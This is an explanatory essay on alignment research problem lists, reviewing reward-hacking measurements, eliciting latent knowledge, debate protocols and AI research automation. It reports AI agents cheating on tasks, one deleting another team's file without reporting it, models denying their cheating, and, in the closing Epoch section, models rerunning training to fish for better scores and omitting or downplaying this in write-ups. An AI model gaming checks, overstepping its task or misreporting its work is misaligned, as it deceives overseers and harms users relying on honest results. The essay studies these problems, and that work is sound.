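| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The term has become broader since 2016. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. In 2016 that would have counted as a negative side effect.

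The gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute found more uniform rates on cybersecurity tasks, where cheating means going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are lower bounds, since the AI monitor that looked for cheating can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's conclusion that cheating depends strongly on training methods, not just on capability. The two sets of tests are too different to show whether cheating has fallen over time.

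Penalizing the cheating that a detector catches during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected cheats, but store what it learns in a separate set of parameters that they delete after training. This also removed some cheats that the detector had missed, though so far only in small models.

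Agents can also pick up cheating from each other after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

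The 2016 list therefore described the problem well years before it mattered commercially, but nobody has solved it. It is hard to tell how much of the later work the list inspired, because companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to stop the agents from cheating. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Such a race could lead companies to train for the test, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

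### A wider list in 2021

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes their paper as complementing the 2016 list with a wider idea of safety.

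"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested research directions but did not define what would count as solving the problems in its four areas. The Center for AI Safety, run by the paper's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, later offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, in categories close to the paper's. The prizes moved some effort towards measuring the problems, which is easier to reward than solving them.

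### The guarded diamond

Christiano, another author of the 2016 list, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The system may have worked out that this will happen, while people see only a video in which the diamond looks safe. The problem is to get the system to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

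One approach is to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions, using cases where people know the right answers. But a reporter that translates the information in that state would pass this training, and so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answers for training.

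The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method that works even in the worst case. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC explains that for every training strategy it had considered, it could describe a case in which the system would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. For example, training could favour reporters that need little computation, in the hope that simulating a person takes a lot. But in some systems, translation might take even more.

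This made it unusually clear to entrants when a proposal had failed, since one counterexample was enough to defeat it. It was harder to tell whether a proposal had succeeded, because someone might still think of a counterexample, and nobody had an exact definition of what a system "knows".

By 14 January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 proposals from 25 people for its ELK contest, and it awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. When the contest closed in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem, but the contest attracted people to it. Jacob Hilton, another winner, later joined ARC, and Marks later studied hidden objectives in language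 models at Anthropic.

ARC itself moved on to the mathematical question of how to formalize the presumption that things are independent until one finds a reason they are not. Number theorists already reason this way. Near a large number n, about one number in every log n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below one million that differ by 2. The true number is 8,169. Correcting for known connections, such as the fact that n + 2 is odd whenever n is, raises the estimate to about 8,250.

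ARC hoped to explain the behaviour of neural networks with arguments of this kind. Normally the system predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If that explanation does not account for a particular prediction, something else may be producing the picture, and people should investigate. This could reveal the theft without settling what it means for a system to know something, but explaining a network's behaviour this way is also an open problem.

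Other researchers tried a more practical version on language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth. They looked for one that gives confident answers and whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they do in the logical induction market. The method needs no human labels, and it often picked out correct answers. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many other signals pass the same test. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the text, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth. A signal like that is essentially the second reporter, which describes what somebody believes.

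No worst-case solution to ELK appears to have been announced since. The AI Security Institute has encountered a related but more ordinary problem. The Next Web reports that when the institute asked models about their cheating, most did not admit to having done anything wrong. People could check those answers against a record of what the models had done, whereas ELK concerns cases where they have no such record.

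### Longer lists, 2022 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In December 2022 Neel Nanda began publishing 200 open problems in the field, graded by difficulty and with advice on how to start. Many were small enough for a newcomer, such as finding out how a tiny network does simple arithmetic, which makes them more like Erdős's problems than Hilbert's. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them have been solved. By December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and wanted to choose problems where progress could be measured on practical tasks.

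*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in January 2025 by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and many colleagues, covers more basic questions, including how to divide a network into meaningful parts and how to tell whether an explanation is correct. Until researchers agree on how to judge explanations, they will find it hard to say which of Nanda's problems they have solved.

In 2024, Usman Anwar and many co-authors published a broader list, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which describes 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. A list this long leaves out few important topics, but it gives a newcomer little help in choosing between them.

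Anthropic's recommended research directions, also from January 2025, are shorter and reflect what one company wanted outsiders to study. One is to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long out of date, used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. They might well have done this work without the list.

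The UK AI Security Institute funds work on its list through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The agenda is arranged largely by academic field, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, so a specialist can find a suitable question without first learning the vocabulary of alignment. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new backers, and its first round supported 60 projects. These grants are better evidence that a list changed what researchers worked on than any available for the unfunded lists, though some of the recipients were probably already working on similar questions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is also addressed to funders, but it is too recent to judge its effect.

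## Which lessons carry over to alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about whether they should follow mathematicians and break their goal into sharply stated problems. Supporters think such problems attract newcomers, let people check progress and expose hidden assumptions. Critics think such problems draw effort to whatever is easy to state.

### The case for definite problems

Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the 2021 list, and Thomas Woodside have argued that machine learning researchers largely follow benchmarks. People who want the wider field to work on safety should therefore find ways to measure it.

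As in the ELK contest, Christiano looks for methods that work even in the worst case. He alternates between proposing a method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that deliberately deceives people. His main argument for working this way is speed, since he can discard a bad idea without building anything. A method that survived should also work for future systems whose design nobody can yet predict. In 2021 he put the chance of finding such a method at 25% to 50%.

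One of Christiano's stories exposed an assumption in a proposal to search for a description of the world that people can understand and that also predicts what a set of cameras will record. The proposal assumed that a description good enough to predict the video would also contain the facts people care about. Christiano imagined an AI system that makes its predictions by simulating atoms. Its description would predict the video, but people could not learn from it whether someone had tampered with the cameras. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains that same computer. But the problem came back when he gave the system a coarser description that was still alien.

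Christiano concedes that his problem is stated very imprecisely. A computer scientist can describe a network on which an algorithm runs slowly by listing every point and link in it, but nobody can write out a whole world. He takes encouragement from cryptography, where researchers began with stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions. This precedent offers limited comfort, because Christiano also expects that, for most "provably secure" systems, a theorist could easily describe attacks that the proofs do not cover.

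### The case against

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares considers whether each of about a dozen plans would solve the central difficulty if it succeeded. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to many new areas, while the goals people trained into it will not. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, but humans then invented birth control. He expects an ELK reporter to fail when the system's abilities extend in this way, because the system will start to think in concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. Soares is more afraid that people won't work on the central difficulty, which he calls "death by problem not assailed", than that it will be too hard to solve.

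Most of the opponents in the essay are imaginary, and Soares apologizes for probably misrepresenting the real ones. But Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman replied in their own words. They were working on image classifiers trained on faces with words written on them. In training, the expression and the word always agree. The classifier then receives a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It should detect that either feature could explain its training labels, and prompt a person to specify which one matters.

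Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had stopped producing theoretical insights, at least temporarily, and that experiments like this were now producing them. Gorman argued that alignment has to be ready before superintelligence arrives, so researchers must scale the problem down to something they can study today. Soares thought the technique was worth having but could not see how it would help anyone direct a far more capable system towards a chosen goal.

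Soares and Armstrong disagree about a toy analogue. Mathematicians could say exactly which features of finite fields the integers lack, and so why Weil's proof did not transfer to the integers. Neither Soares nor Armstrong can make a similar comparison, because the system they ultimately care about does not exist yet.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. A newcomer to ELK realizes that tampered sensors may leave no sign of tampering, sees no way to begin, turns back to something easier, and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth also considers the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it lacks a shared research framework, and has basically given up hope that this will change. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and have them work mostly apart from the existing field.

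One reviewer of the essay called much of what Wentworth criticizes "correct prioritization by tractability". Another found the essay insightful but doubted that researchers should treat alignment as one big problem, since people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is also gloomy about the state of the field, but treats alignment as a machine learning problem that people can study scientifically as models improve. On that view, the missing concepts may come from experiments.

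Wentworth is probably right that visible results attract funding whether or not they matter. His psychological explanation is harder to assess, because any defence of easier work counts as a rationalization under it.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

As an example of someone who settles for an easy problem, Wentworth invents a newcomer who works on debate. Debate is a good case for checking his charge because it is one of the parts of alignment closest to complexity theory.

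Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer too complicated for a person to check, and the person judges only the small point where the argument ends. Suppose one system writes a large program and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

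In theory, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that when people debated physics questions under such rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody, including that debater, could locate.

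Prime numbers provide a simple example. If N is a prime above 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N always leaves the remainder 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A similar test works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, whose factors may be far too hard to find. Suppose that N is the product of two large primes and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false. Her opponent knows this, but he would have to find the factor to say which one. If he guesses, she divides that range into four again.

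Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is known to be hard. They found no such warning sign in the physics debates, because honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 claims each before they were half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. They concluded that the original hope for debate was "overly optimistic", and that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few.

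This resembles the barrier results in complexity theory and the parity problem in that the method cannot distinguish a good case from a bad one. But it is not a theorem, because Barnes and Christiano reported only that they saw no way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. That left open whether different rules would help.

One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be impossibly long even when the AI system's own computation is short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles instead. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The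 prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if that direction is right and loses points if it is wrong. The two repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge.

In the example with four ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and says that 75% is too low. If a person could judge the claim immediately, the prover would gain 0.25 points if it is true and lose 0.75 points if it is false. The prover's average gain would be zero, so the estimator no longer has to find the factor.

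Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way while using computing power within a factor of 2^(3q) of hers, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

An honest prover can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so the claim about the majority is ρ-stable with ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps of an argument to be correct, ρ is 100.

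The protocol therefore rejects some correct but fragile arguments, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones. Even for stable arguments, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the debate goes d levels deep, or 1/4,096 with ρ = 4 and five levels. The guarantee also requires that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in her argument. The abstract's claim that the protocol will "mitigate" obfuscation is more accurate than the title's "avoiding".

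The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three of the paper's present authors were able to find and fix the mistake because the claim was exact. Wentworth's criticism does not fully apply to this work, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the conditions under which their theorem would apply to training. It is still unknown whether the important arguments are stable and whether training would produce the behaviour the theorem describes. Soares could also object that the theorem does not show whether a system trained this way would stay honest in very different situations.

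### Differences from mathematics

The debate theorem is about a game, but there is no agreed test for whether alignment has succeeded. Mathematicians who disagree about whether Hilbert's 13th problem is solved still agree about which theorems people have proved. Soares and Armstrong, by contrast, could agree on everything an image classifier did and still disagree about whether it was progress.

Mathematical problems also stay the same while people work on them. Wiles proved the statement that Fermat wrote down, whereas a safety method tested on one AI model may fail on the next. This is a good reason to prefer worst cases, as Christiano does. But even when a particular solution stops working, the description of the problem can still apply to newer models, as the 2016 description of reward hacking does.

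Number theorists could leave Pheidas's plan for the tenth problem unfinished for 26 years without endangering anyone. In alignment, Soares estimated that the theoretical research he found most relevant would take about a century at its recent pace, and he does not expect to have that long. A deadline strengthens the case for working on tractable problems, if solving them would help. A deadline also makes relying on one approach risky. Christiano gave a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and wanted theory and experiments to proceed at the same time.

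Wrongly declaring a problem solved would also do more harm in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians accepted a wrong answer to Hilbert's 21st problem for about 80 years with little harm, but a developer who wrongly trusts a safety method may release a dangerous system. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, warned that describing today's image classifiers as aligned would create a false sense of progress.

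A correct solution to an alignment problem can still do harm. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the oversight method behind ChatGPT, is a plausible example. Unexpected uses are usually a reason to work on a mathematical problem, but they are a weaker reason to work on an alignment problem because some of them may be harmful.

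### When AI can solve exactly stated problems

AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. If someone can state an alignment question as precisely, an AI system may soon answer it, so stating the right question is likely to be the bottleneck. For example, an AI system might prove a better theorem about stable arguments in debate, and Lean could check the proof, but people would still have to decide whether the theorem's definition of stability fits the arguments they need to judge.

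Much alignment research consists of experiments, however, and an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI systems are less reliable at experimental work (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a recent technique developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that technique.

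GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain by a generous measure, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both models also overstated how novel their methods were.

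The task had a definite score to beat, but a model could get closer to it by luck over repeated attempts, whereas repeated attempts do not help a false proof get past Lean. A problem list that invites AI systems to run experiments therefore needs tests that are hard to pass by chance or by cheating. Such tests are especially hard to design in alignment, where the problem may be that a system behaves well only when someone is testing it.

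The test covered only one technique, and its results may not apply to newer models. By the time Epoch finished its write-up, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had come out and apparently memorized the human paper, so the task no longer measured whether they could invent something. They still failed to match the paper's result, which suggests carrying out an idea was also difficult for them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which six models attempted tasks from the group's own work. Despite the rapid progress, none met Epoch's standard for employees. Owen and Bye point out that, for now, a person has to check all of an AI system's research carefully, which removes some of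 the benefit of delegating it.
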